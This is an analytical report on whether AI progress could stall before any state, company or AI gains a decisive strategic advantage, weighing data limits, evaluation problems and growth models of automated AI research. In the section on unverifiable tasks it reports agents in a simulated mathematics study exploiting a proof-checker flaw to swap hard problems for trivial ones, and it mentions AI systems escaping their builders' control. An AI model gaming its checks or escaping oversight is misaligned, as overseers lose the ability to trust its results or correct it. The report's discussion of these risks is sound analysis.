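# Whether AI progress could stall before giving any one actor a decisive strategic advantage

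## What a decisive strategic advantage is, and which claims have to be judged

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other resources large enough for one actor to achieve "complete world domination". The actor could be a state, a company, a small group inside either, or an AI system working for its own ends. Most of the current debate concerns the United States and China, and one route to dominance in which AI systems take over the research that improves AI, progress speeds up, and whoever was slightly ahead when this began ends up far ahead. Progress might also slow or stop before anyone gains such an advantage, because the research becomes too hard or because people halt it.

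### How high the bar is

Whether an actor has a decisive strategic advantage depends on what everyone else has. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry gives the example of a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 but might not be enough today. By the same reasoning, an AI system that would overwhelm rivals who have no AI might do little against rivals whose own system is six months older. The entry adds that domination may be much harder than destruction, since the winner may also have to be safe from present and future attack. A state that could destroy every rival but would be destroyed in return does not have a decisive strategic advantage.

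No historical case is a clear example of a decisive strategic advantage. In the online discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), one reader proposed the Spanish conquests in the Americas, where a few hundred men twice overthrew an empire of millions. Others replied that the conquests owed much to epidemics and that local rebels joined the Spanish in large numbers. Another candidate was the American monopoly on nuclear weapons after 1945. A reader objected that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing a large part of its territory and most of its factories in 1941 and 1942, so a handful of bombs might not have defeated it. Grace commented that the United States was already a large fraction of the world, and that a small group would have found the same feat much harder.

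The nuclear case also shows that an actor can have an advantage without using it. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* recounts that the mathematician John von Neumann wanted to strike the Soviet Union in 1947. The United States instead let its nuclear monopoly lapse. So the world could escape domination because the leader holds back, which is much less reassuring than if no one ever gains such an advantage.

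People who favour racing for advanced AI seldom use Bostrom's term. In the 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, described a coalition of democracies that would use AI to gain "robust military superiority" as a stick and offer a share of AI's benefits as a carrot. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted a "decisive economic and military advantage" in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, and compared it to the advantage in the 1991 Gulf War. In that war, a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed Iraq's army, then the fourth-largest in the world, in 100 hours of ground fighting. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years on superintelligence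 could matter as much, and that a lead of months might be enough if the intelligence explosion is fast enough.

Mateusz, whose 2025 post for the research group Convergence Analysis criticizes the case for racing, treats both phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's. That seems too quick. The coalition of 1991 won about as completely as an army can, yet the Iraqi government stayed in power for another twelve years. Mateusz also lists Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as wars in which the far stronger side failed to get the regime it wanted. Defeating an army doesn't by itself give control of a country, and Bostrom's definition requires control everywhere at once. Aschenbrenner does go further than the Gulf War comparison, arguing that superintelligence could find the quietest submarines, sabotage missile launchers with tiny drones and intercept whatever was left, so that even a nuclear deterrent would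 fail. If all of that came true, it would meet or nearly meet Bostrom's definition.

Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that a nation three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. The analogy leaves out the steps a sceptic would want to check. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, how long it would last, and how a somewhat better model would lead to military domination.

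A leader could also gain a valuable advantage that is not decisive. Mateusz describes a United States that could win a war against China and its partners, but only with heavy losses, and one that could negotiate from a stronger position but would still have to compromise. Governments would value either advantage highly, but an argument that a leader would gain one of them does not show that it would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

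### Why AI might produce one

Better missiles or aircraft have not let anyone dominate the world, so AI would need some special property to make that possible, and the one usually proposed is speed. In a discussion hosted by KatjaGrace, the AI researcher Paul Christiano agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability could lead to a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. Without rapid change, Christiano saw little reason to regard AI as exceptional.

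I. J. Good gave the best-known account of how change could be that fast in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one again, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good called this process an intelligence explosion. The term now covers any acceleration of AI progress in which AI doing AI research compresses years of advances into months or less.

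The longer extract from Good in *Technological Singularity* includes the proviso that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and a forecast that such a machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century. The forecast was wrong, but that doesn't refute his argument, which is about what would follow once the machine exists.

But a machine's ability to design a better one shows only that improvement continues for at least one more round, not that the rounds get faster. If the difficulty of finding each improvement grows faster than the machines' ability to find it, progress slows down even when machines do all the work. The growth mathematics depends on this balance. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) therefore uses "recursive self-improvement" for the whole range of cases, from a true explosion to a modest speed-up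 to gains that quickly fizzle out.

Good also set the threshold higher than the loop requires. For the process to start, an AI system has to be good at AI research, but it doesn't have to surpass everyone at everything. Some of this is already happening. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because of AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI. People still take part in that work, and it is unclear how strong the feedback will become.

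Two points on the scale of AI capability come up often. Human-level knowledge-work AI can do most jobs done at a computer about as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans, or than large human organisations, across most cognitive tasks. Many writers use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for AI near the lower point, and some reserve "superintelligence" for a system that exceeds the combined intelligence of humanity, as *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) notes. The definitions refer to most jobs and most tasks because AI systems improve unevenly, and a model may surpass every expert in one field but do worse than a trainee in another.

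Recent US government usage has made the term "superintelligence" ambiguous. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order replacing "Artificial Intelligence" as a government term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). The new term is "Super Intelligence", and The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026) describes the change as a rebranding across federal agencies. In official use the term can therefore mean AI of any strength, but this report uses it in its technical sense.

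### Four theses about racing

The case for racing contains several claims that people tend to accept or reject as a bundle. Mateusz separates four:

- The theoretical thesis: it is possible to develop an AI technology that would give one of today's superpowers a decisive strategic advantage.
- The hegemony thesis: other things being equal, it would be good for the United States to get this advantage first.
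- The practical thesis: the United States can get it in present technological, social and political conditions, soon enough to justify the investment.
- The race thesis: trying to get it is the best bet for making American values prevail, even if rivals or allies react with hostility.

Of the three theses, a stall, meaning a halt or sharp slowdown in the growth of AI capabilities, threatens only the practical one. If capabilities stop growing well short of what domination would take, the United States cannot have the advantage soon, and perhaps not at all. Even a long delay weakens the thesis, since Mateusz argues that the longer the effort takes, the more likely chance events are to decide who gets there first. A stall doesn't affect the theoretical thesis, because a technology may be possible and still be a century away. Nor does it affect the hegemony thesis, which is a judgement about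 values that no fact about the speed of research could settle.

The practical thesis could also fail without a stall, if rivals copy or steal each advance quickly enough to stay close, or if the leader loses control of its own systems. Amadori and colleagues use this last possibility to distinguish what they call the dominance doctrine from the extinction doctrine. The two largely agree about how fast and how far AI will advance, but disagree about whether the humans who build superintelligence will still be directing it. Under the extinction doctrine, a state that won the race could not use its superintelligence to dominate others, because it would not control it. Evidence against the practical thesis is therefore not necessarily reassuring. As Mateusz says, an AI system might be able to wreck civilisation without being able to give one side control of the world.

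The race thesis depends on the practical thesis because the attempt to gain a decisive advantage itself provokes rivals and leads to haste on safety, and only gaining the advantage would justify those harms. This dependence is a matter of degree, since an advocate of racing need not be certain of success. Someone who puts the chance of attaining world dominance at one in ten may still think the prize, or the danger of a rival winning it, worth the risk. The defensive argument, that America must race so that China does not get there first, also depends on the practical thesis, because it assumes that China could get there. Wanting good AI for ordinary reasons of trade and defence requires none of the four theses.

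### Where progress could level off

In some models of self-improving AI, capability rises to infinity at a finite date. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this literally; the usual view is that some limit flattens the curve first. On that view, progress levels off in every scenario, and the scenarios differ importantly in how high it levels off and how quickly it gets there. It helps to distinguish four outcomes.

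Progress may stall before AI reaches human level at knowledge work. Mateusz considers that the frontier could prove harder to push than expected, funding and interest could collapse, or companies could turn to narrower tools because they are more profitable. Such a stall would leave existing systems in use, and it comes closest to ruling out a decisive advantage from AI. It would also have to come soon. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that models already produced most of the code at the major AI companies, and that a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" was likely within a year or two if existing trends held. Amodei sells such models and has reason to be bullish, but even if his forecast is wrong by several years, little time remains for such a stall.

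AI may instead reach human-level knowledge work and flatten out shortly above it. Machines would then do most computer-based jobs, including AI research. This resembles what Amadori and colleagues call the replacement doctrine, on which AI takes over much human work but gives no actor a military technology that prevails over all others. But a plateau at this level might not prevent dominance, because software can be copied. Amodei pictures a virtual nation of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million each assigned to military strategy, drone manufacture and weapons research. Those geniuses are abler than merely skilled workers, but much of their advantage comes from their number, and the side with more chips could run more copies.

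A third possibility is an acceleration that ends early. Automated research sets off a burst of progress, which fades as the remaining improvements become too hard to find, leaving capability above human level but not enormously so. The burst itself may be the dangerous period. If progress runs at five times the ordinary pace, a rival four months behind is missing what would once have been twenty months of progress. The rival can catch up once the burst is over, so much depends on whether the leader could do something irreversible before that happens.

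The acceleration may instead continue deep into superintelligence before anything stops it. This is the future the dominance doctrine describes, in which the leader's advantage in AI research reinforces itself, and the leader then uses its AI to develop weapons and defences until it can neutralise opponents cheaply. Progress would still plateau eventually, but too late to matter. Even so, dominance would not follow automatically, since a rival might have stolen the decisive system, or the system might have escaped everyone's control.

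### Unlikely and avoidable

Whether these outcomes are likely is a separate question from whether they are avoidable. An outcome is likely if it will probably happen given what people will probably do, and avoidable if some group of people could prevent it by choosing to. A stall can happen because ideas, chips or electricity run short, or because people choose to impose one. As ways to do this, Ord mentions limits on how much capability may rise per month, enforced pauses when systems reach set levels, and bans on particular ways of using AI to improve AI.

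Proposals of this sort have moved quickly into the mainstream. In January 2026 Amodei called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable" (quoted in the LessWrong discussion *Dario Amodei The Adolescence of Technology*). By September he was calling for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, but asks for speed limits that would prevent full recursive self-improvement. The nonprofit AI Futures Project goes further and wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its researchers do not think that people can prevent superintelligence altogether.

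A slowdown can still leave one actor with a decisive advantage. The September essay presents pacing as a way to gain time for safety work without giving up the American lead. If that worked, the leader would develop advanced AI later and more carefully, but would still be ahead. A deliberate stall protects against domination only if it lasts, if others catch up during it, or if the actors use the time to agree on limits to what a leader may do. Agreement between the two main rivals is doubtful at present. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported the president's refusal in October, although the White House had by then taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed.

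Confusing the two ideas can do practical harm. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a decisive advantage at one in five, partly because they expect governments to step in. If officials take that low figure as a reason to relax, the chance goes up. The opposite mistake is to treat a highly probable outcome as inevitable. Amodei objects to picturing AI risk as "grim cosmic dice" because the odds depend on what builders and governments do. He is right that they do, but a danger that several rivals could avoid by acting together may still be likely, because they may fail to do so.

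Someone judging whether a decisive advantage can be avoided therefore has to answer these questions in order. Where could AI progress stop, and what would stop it? If AI takes over AI research, will progress speed up or fade, and what measurements would show which is happening? How large a lead would the front-runner have, and would it be enough for a decisive advantage? Could one side dominate even if progress stopped at human level? Does the hope or fear of dominance drive the actors into a race they can no longer choose to stop?

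## Where AI progress could stop, and what would stop it

*From AGI to ASI*, by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), lists obstacles that could slow or stop AI on the way to superintelligence: a shortage of training data, the cost of scaling, the limits of neural networks, an inability to form new concepts, a lack of good ways to measure improvement, research getting harder, and people choosing to slow down. The researchers don't claim to know which of these would only slow progress and which would halt it for years.

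Anything that stops AI progress would have to outweigh very fast growth in the inputs to AI. Effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it, grows about tenfold a year on Genewein and colleagues' conservative estimate. Better chips contribute a factor of about 1.5, rising investment about 2.5 and better algorithms about 3. How much this growth improves AI's abilities is much less certain. If each step in ability takes ten times the effective compute of the last, tenfold growth produces only one step a year.

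### Running out of text, and out of money

Language models first learn to predict human writing, a stage called pretraining. Companies have enlarged their models faster than people produce new text worth learning from, and Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that high-quality text will run out later this decade. Images and video would extend the supply, though perhaps not for long. This "data wall" would take effect early, either before AI matches skilled people at most computer-based work or soon after, because a model that learns by imitation has little to imitate beyond the best human work.

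Models can write their own training data to make up for a shortage, but a model that simply trains on its own output again and again stops improving and can get worse. A better method resembles the one used by AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. AlphaZero used a neural network to guide a search through possible moves. The search found better moves than the network did alone, and training on those moves improved the next version of the network. A language model can likewise use extra computing time on a question, keep its best attempts, and learn to produce answers of that quality directly. Running simulated environments on more chips provides further data.

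Companies already train models on generated data at large scale. Over the past year, the training stages after pretraining, which use synthetic tasks and curated data, have started to use as much computing power as pretraining, or more. The shortage of text therefore looks more likely to slow progress than to stop it. But generated data won't help much where there is no reliable way to pick out a language model's best attempts. AlphaZero could learn from its own games because the rules of chess determined which ones it had won.

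Money could run out too. Investment that grows 2.5-fold a year grows about 100-fold in five years and nearly 10,000-fold in ten, which nobody can sustain unless AI earns enough to pay for it. Adding chips also brings smaller gains as models grow, because the chips spend more of their time moving data instead of calculating. If investors lost patience before AI could do most computer-based jobs, progress could stall below human level.

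However, cost should limit progress less once AI can do most office work, because it could then earn much of what office workers now earn. Progress that comes mainly from better algorithms would also need less new investment, although finding those algorithms may take a lot of computing power. If spending froze, existing abilities would remain and keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues expect the computing cost of a fixed AI task to fall at least fourfold a year even without growth in investment. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten.

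### What neural networks may be unable to learn

Progress could stall because large neural networks might be the wrong kind of system for reaching human-level AI. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that current methods won't reach human level without additions. A model's parameters, the numbers that store what it has learned, don't change after training, so the model doesn't get better at a job over several months as a new employee does. Models also struggle to plan robustly and to handle very long tasks.

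Some faults may be harder to fix because they come from learning on a fixed collection of other people's text. The text doesn't mark how uncertain each statement was, which may be one reason models state falsehoods with confidence. A record of what an expert did also tends to leave out what the expert knew at the time, so a model that imitates the record can learn the action without learning when to take it. If researchers couldn't fix such faults within the present approach, AI would stall below human level or a little above it.

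There is a theoretical argument that the current approach can go much further. AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent, combines a predictor with a planner. The predictor considers every computable hypothesis about the agent's surroundings, giving more weight to simpler ones, and the planner chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, but pretraining a huge network to predict text roughly approximates the predictor, and letting the network search and plan approximates the planner. Genewein and colleagues regard this as some support for the current approach, not proof. The practical record seems to be stronger evidence, because all the faults they list have eased to some degree in newer models as companies added components without starting again.

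This record doesn't remove the doubt raised in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026). Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, expects models to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large clusters of chips. That would make experiments far easier, but he doesn't think it would make the models "dramatically different in nature". If the next advance needs a new idea, better engineering helps only to the extent that trying many ideas quickly is a good way to find one.

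AI's ability to form new ideas may also be limited by what Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. One of them, Alexander Lerchner, formulated the hypothesis that a system trained on human writing can absorb and recombine the concepts in it but can't form new ones from raw observation. They imagine a modern model trained on as much text as today's, but with only the science known before Newton. They think it highly improbable that this model would reason its way to general relativity without the concepts of calculus, gravitation or electromagnetism.

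That is probably right, but no single person in 1600 could have done it either. It took a whole society several centuries, with telescopes and laboratories. The thought experiment shows that reading isn't enough, but it leaves open what a model could do if it also ran experiments. But experiments can't go faster than the chemical reactions and living organisms they study. If AI needs experiments to form new concepts, individual systems would level off near human level and then improve at roughly the pace of ordinary empirical science. That would probably rule out an explosion.

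Recent results in mathematics and physics are the best evidence against the barrier. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists what AI systems helped produce within ten days in November 2026, including a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years, and a candidate framework for a quantum theory of gravity. Human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. The proof shows that AI can solve a problem that defeated the best mathematicians for generations, which makes it hard to defend the idea that its abilities merely reflect speed and memory. But a human posed that problem, and a new theory of gravity would come closer to a new concept if experiments supported it.

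The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson includes a chapter on conceptual breakthroughs that can take a century to verify. An AI system could form an important new concept this year, but people might not recognise it for decades, which would be too late for a training process that needed to reward it.

### Where nobody can check the answer

This difficulty extends well beyond great scientific ideas. Much recent progress comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on this kind of training, explains that it can go beyond imitation because nobody has to show the model how to reach a solution, as long as a program can check whether the model has reached one. For example, a program can check whether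 a mathematical answer matches the known result or whether a software patch passes its tests.

No program can check whether a military strategy is sound or a business plan is wise. Developers can instead use weaker signals, such as human ratings, another model's judgment or the model's confidence in its own answer. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey of systems that improve themselves, ranks signals by reliability, with mathematical proof checkers at the top and a model's own confidence at the bottom. It reports that self-improvement is strongest where the signal is most reliable, though it describes this as a qualitative pattern and not a measured law.

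The survey also describes an experiment in which models from three providers criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds with no outside signal. The amount that changed in substance fell by 55% during the experiment, and the models were rewording their answers without improving them. A single check against outside information, in the third round, restarted progress.

A poor signal can be worse than none. Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one once people or machines optimise for it. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) gives a worked example in which a model produces many candidate solutions and a checker selects the best. When the checker executed the solutions, the true score of the selected one kept rising with the number of candidates, up to 0.83. When the checker was a trained model that estimated correctness, the true score peaked at around 512 candidates and fell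 to 0.10 at 2,048, while the checker's estimate kept rising. With more candidates, the system was more likely to find a wrong answer that the checker rated highly, so using more computing power past the peak made the results worse.

The experiment shows why spending more on chips can't make up for a weak signal, but it doesn't establish that progress must end this way, because a company would notice a collapse that large and retrain its checker. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a related limit. If proposed changes may refer to the checker itself, no checking procedure that always finishes can accept every real improvement and reject every false one. The limit disappears when developers use only a bounded test and a finite number of proposals, as they do in practice. But then the guarantee covers only the score on that test, and by Goodhart's law, that score can stop tracking real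 improvement once it becomes the target.

Even the most reliable checkers have bugs. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of AI agents proved increasingly hard conjectures for a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a flaw in the proof-checking software that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott. The researchers who ran the study think these objectors could have contained the cheating with the power to impose sanctions. AI systems might therefore help to police the tests, but they would have to be hard to persuade and unwilling to collude.

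The problem gets worse above human level, because people can no longer compare a system's answers with their own. Progress would then become very uneven. AI might be far better than any human at mathematics and programming but only about as good as a skilled person at work that can't be tested quickly, which would end an explosion early in many of the fields that matter. Ord goes further, arguing that even unlimited effective compute might not produce a system that surpasses humans in every field if training has no reliable way to rate its output.

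Whether this would prevent a decisive advantage depends on which fields the advantage requires. Breaking into computer systems is easy to check because an attack either works or doesn't. Genewein and colleagues mention AI that found and confirmed nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. A judgment about how a rival government would respond to such an attack is very hard to check.

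### One training environment at a time

Tom Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) is the most developed argument that these gaps will hold AI back. Reed accepts that AI may soon automate AI research, but denies that general superintelligence would quickly follow inside an isolated data centre. He argues that models get good at what they practise, which is why a model could outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam without being close to able to practise law, and still lose at noughts and crosses.

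Practice takes place in training environments, which are simulated tasks with a grader. Reed cites an account by Mechanize, a company that builds these environments, in which one engineer spends a week fixing one observed failure in a leading model. He doubts that anyone can reach superintelligence this way. *State of play of AI progress*, an earlier piece in Lambert's newsletter, similarly describes researchers solving the domains they focus on, with each further task taking more to solve than the last.

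Reed argues that for most tasks there are no examples to learn from, so better algorithms that let models learn from far fewer examples would not be enough. The internet is full of writing about how to run a company, but it has almost no record of the thousands of steps someone took to run one. He compares training on such material to training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of chess games. Programming is the exception, because the code available online is the work itself.

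Reed also doesn't think simulation can fill the gap, because automated researchers would have trouble telling whether a simulated skill was real. He notes that human maintainers would reject almost half of the software changes that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a programming test. His more speculative reason, drawn from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that some information, such as which product people will prefer, doesn't exist until people choose, so even a perfect simulator could not contain it. Reed concludes that superintelligence is possible but will arrive through years of use in the real economy. He admits that some of this is guesswork and that he would like it to be true.

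One reply is that AI can build the environments. *UI-Mate* (2026) describes an automated process for creating training tasks for agents that operate ordinary software through the screen. For every task, the process produces a starting state, an example of the finished state, and a grading program that must score the first as 0 and the second as 1. A separate stage tests and repairs the grading programs, because one can pass that check and still fail to match the task's instruction. If such methods spread, the week of an engineer's time would no longer be the constraint. But they work best for tasks done inside a computer, and they don't address Reed's point about markets.

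A second reply is that skills transfer from one field to another. Yin, Fu and colleagues tested this on small language models in *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), keeping the training method and the number of training questions fixed. They rewarded one copy of a model for correct answers to mathematics problems. Its score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 58.5% to 82.9%, although the training questions contained almost no programming. Skills transferred well between these two fields, where answers can be checked, but less well to open-ended conversation. There, the model's win rate on a standard comparison rose from 4.3% to 29.9%, while another copy, trained on conversation with scores from a model of human preferences, reached 61.2%. That second copy did about as well as the first on most of the mathematics tests. Training a model on 46 times as many checkable questions from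 many fields raised the conversation win rate to only 30.3%.

As Reed would expect, adding more checkable questions did not make up for lacking the right kind of feedback. But training with a learned judge worked well for conversation, so training doesn't require a strict test of correctness. The main weakness of this evidence is that another AI model decided which conversations were better, and a system trained to score well with one automatic judge may partly have learned to score well with automatic judges in general. The result also may not extend to tasks as different from conversation as running a factory.

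Benjamin Todd argues in *“Unverifiable” tasks won't stop AI progress* (2026) that people mistake AI being worse at some tasks for AI not improving at them. He finds rapid progress almost everywhere he looks, including on a benchmark of over a thousand conceptual arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to check. Research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, but probably still fast. He argues that tasks vary in how easy they are to check, and that the usual training methods still work when checking is slow but take longer. He thinks four more years of current trends would probably make AI superhuman at many of these tasks.

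Todd's evidence is limited because benchmarks can't measure progress on work that nobody can score. Still, his explanation fits the overall pattern better than a hard barrier would. If AI systems had stopped improving at such work while improving quickly at mathematics, people who use them for ordinary work should have noticed by now.

The two writers disagree most sharply about learning algorithms. Todd thinks discovering a much more efficient way to learn is a checkable task, which AI might complete in as little as a year. Reed says nobody can tell which learning algorithm is best without testing them on a broad set of real problems. A laboratory could partly judge an algorithm by using it to train a system in some fields and measuring how fast the system learns others it has never seen. This test would work to the extent that fields with known answers resemble those without them, and nobody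 knows how similar they are.

Reed's argument also covers only a data centre cut off from the world, whereas the leading companies have enormous numbers of users whose work supplies the feedback he says they need. He allows that a company could also build its own factories to collect data. If he is right, the acceleration takes years instead of months, and customers and rivals can see it happening. That would make a surprise breakaway less likely, but it would also favour whichever company or country deployed its AI most widely.

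### How high the ceiling is

Ord lists six ceilings that could end an explosion, from the highest to the lowest:

- **Intelligence itself.** Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game with the odds against it, and could not predict chaotic systems far ahead.
- **Intelligence for given resources.** The solar system has one star, and expansion beyond it would be slow.
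- **The type of hardware.** The best possible silicon chip may fall far short of what physics allows.
- **The type of algorithm.** The best possible neural network may fall far short of the best use of the same chips.
- **Training data.** The available data leaves out context and much of what people know but can't put into words.
- **The starting system.** Limitations in the AI that begins the process may stop it before it meets any of the others.

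People often assume that an explosion would run to the top of this list. Ord's mathematics shows why it need not. Let A stand for capability. In ordinary exponential growth, capability rises at the rate kA, where k is a constant. Adding a small drag gives

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

where K is a very large number. While A is small the second term hardly matters and growth looks purely exponential. As A approaches K, the second term cancels the first and growth stops. For an explosion, Ord replaces kA with a faster-growing function f(A) and the drag with another function g(A), which starts near zero. Capability levels off at the point where the two are equal, and that point can lie anywhere. The drag might reflect a system approaching perfection. It might also reflect the strain of a design that has become too large or complicated, and then growth could stop well short of the best possible system.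 The early part of the curve would look almost the same in either case.

The outcome of a race depends partly on how capable AI can become before progress stops, and on whether that limit is the same for everyone. If chips or physics set the limit, a follower who can get the same chips will eventually reach the leader's level. If the data or the starting system sets it, two intelligence explosions could end at different levels, and the side with the better starting point might stay ahead even after both had stopped.

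The ultimate limits on AI give little guidance about what it could do in practice. Genewein and colleagues point out that no computer will ever play provably perfect chess, because the number of possible games is too large, yet programs play superb chess on very modest hardware. An AI system that falls short of perfection may still be able to outmatch every opponent.

### Millions of copies at human level

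Several of the obstacles would leave individual systems at about the level of a skilled person. Genewein and colleagues reply that this might not stop AI as a whole, because an organisation of many human-level systems might count as superintelligent. They cite an estimate that the number of AI workers could grow about 25-fold a year. At that rate, a thousand copies would become more than fifteen million in three years, and each might also work much faster than a person.

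This reply assumes that effective compute keeps growing after AI ability stops improving. Whether it does depends on what caused the plateau. If AI can't form new concepts, or developers can't measure further improvement, companies can keep adding chips and running more copies. If money or electricity has run out, the number of copies grows much more slowly, through better chips and more efficient software.

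It also assumes that the copies can work together. Copies of one system can share a goal and exchange information very quickly. Human organisations need layers of managers because one person can talk to only a few others at a time, while an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. But some problems can't be split up and worked on in parallel, and larger groups spend more effort on coordination.

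The weaker assumption is that the group would be diverse. Human groups do better than individuals partly because their members know different things and make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model share their training and probably many of their blind spots. Suppose each member of a group of 101 answers a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all make the same errors, the majority is right only 60% of the time, however large the group. Different instructions or experience might make copies diverge enough to help. Genewein and colleagues call this an open question, and note that specialisation in today's AI groups is often superficial, so most of the gain comes from working in parallel.

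The argument from copies is therefore strongest for work that people can divide up and check, such as searching for software flaws or testing thousands of designs in a good simulator. A plateau in individual ability would hardly slow such work. The argument is weakest for problems that need a concept none of the copies can form or a judgement none of them can test. Researchers could find out how far the argument extends by measuring, on both kinds of problem, how performance changes as a group grows from ten agents to a thousand to a million.

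### Evidence that would decide

The stopping points below are for individual systems, and groups of copies might go further.

| Cause | Likely stopping point | Strongest counter | Observation that would decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data wall | Before human level, or just above it | Models generate data through search, simulation and practice | Whether models trained mostly on generated data keep improving outside mathematics and programming |
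| Cost of scaling | Before human level, if AI earns too little | Revenue from AI, and falling cost per task | Whether AI revenue keeps pace with spending on chips and power |
| Limits of neural networks | Before human level, or just above it | Known faults keep easing as developers add components | Whether models begin to learn lasting skills on the job |
| Abstraction barrier | Near human level, then the pace of ordinary science | AI has settled problems that defeated human experts, and can learn from experiments | Whether scientists adopt a concept that AI originated and experiments confirm its predictions |
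| Evaluation problem | An early end to an explosion, with AI far above human level only where answers are easy to check | Learned judges, transfer between fields, and feedback from real use | Whether hard-to-check skills, judged by results in real use, stay a couple of years behind or fall further back |
| Limits of hardware and physics | Deep into superintelligence | New types of chip, up to the limits of physics | Whether gains in computing per chip and per unit of energy fade despite much greater research effort |

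## Whether automated AI research would speed up or fade out

Once AI systems do AI research, how quickly progress reaches its ceilings depends on two opposing effects. Better systems enlarge the research workforce, but each improvement takes more work to find than the last. The economist Charles Jones modeled these effects in 1995 to explain economic growth, and many forecasts of an intelligence explosion adapt his model.

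### The standard model

Let A stand for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets out of a given amount of computing power, and let L stand for research labour. In the Jones model, efficiency rises at the rate

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

where δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much adding researchers speeds up progress. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make progress twice as fast. It is normally lower, because people working at the same time repeat one another's work and have to coordinate. At λ = 0.6, doubling the workforce makes progress only about 1.5 times as fast.

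The exponent β (beta) represents how much harder ideas get to find. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × L^λ × A^(−β). If β is positive and the workforce stays the same size, this rate falls as A rises. At β = 0.4, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by about a quarter.

There is good evidence that β is positive in most fields. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found in 2020 that maintaining the same rate of progress in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development took far more research labour over time. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) list this as the first of four frictions that could prevent an explosion. Their co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and people from OpenAI and Anthropic.

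The philosopher David Thorstad similarly objects that the case for an intelligence explosion rests on growth assumptions its defenders haven't adequately supported. The historical evidence comes from human workforces, whose size doesn't depend much on what they discover, whereas an AI workforce would grow with every discovery. But this difference doesn't show that the AI workforce would grow fast enough for an intelligence explosion. Answering Thorstad's objection would require good measurements of λ and β.

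The mechanism enters the model through L. Suppose AI does all the research, and let C be the computing power available to run it. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many researchers on the same chips, so L = C × A. Putting this into the first equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

The power of A on the right side of the equation is the growth exponent, p = 1 + λ − β. Doubling A multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because the workforce also doubles, and divides it by 2^β, because ideas become harder to find. Progress therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β (p above 1) and fades if β is larger (p below 1).

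Most published estimates are of the returns to research effort, r = λ/β, rather than p. This ratio is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Both r and p exceed 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, but they are otherwise different. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, r is 1.5 and p is 1.2. The notation is easy to confuse because Ord uses r for the growth exponent, while Chan and colleagues use it for the ratio.

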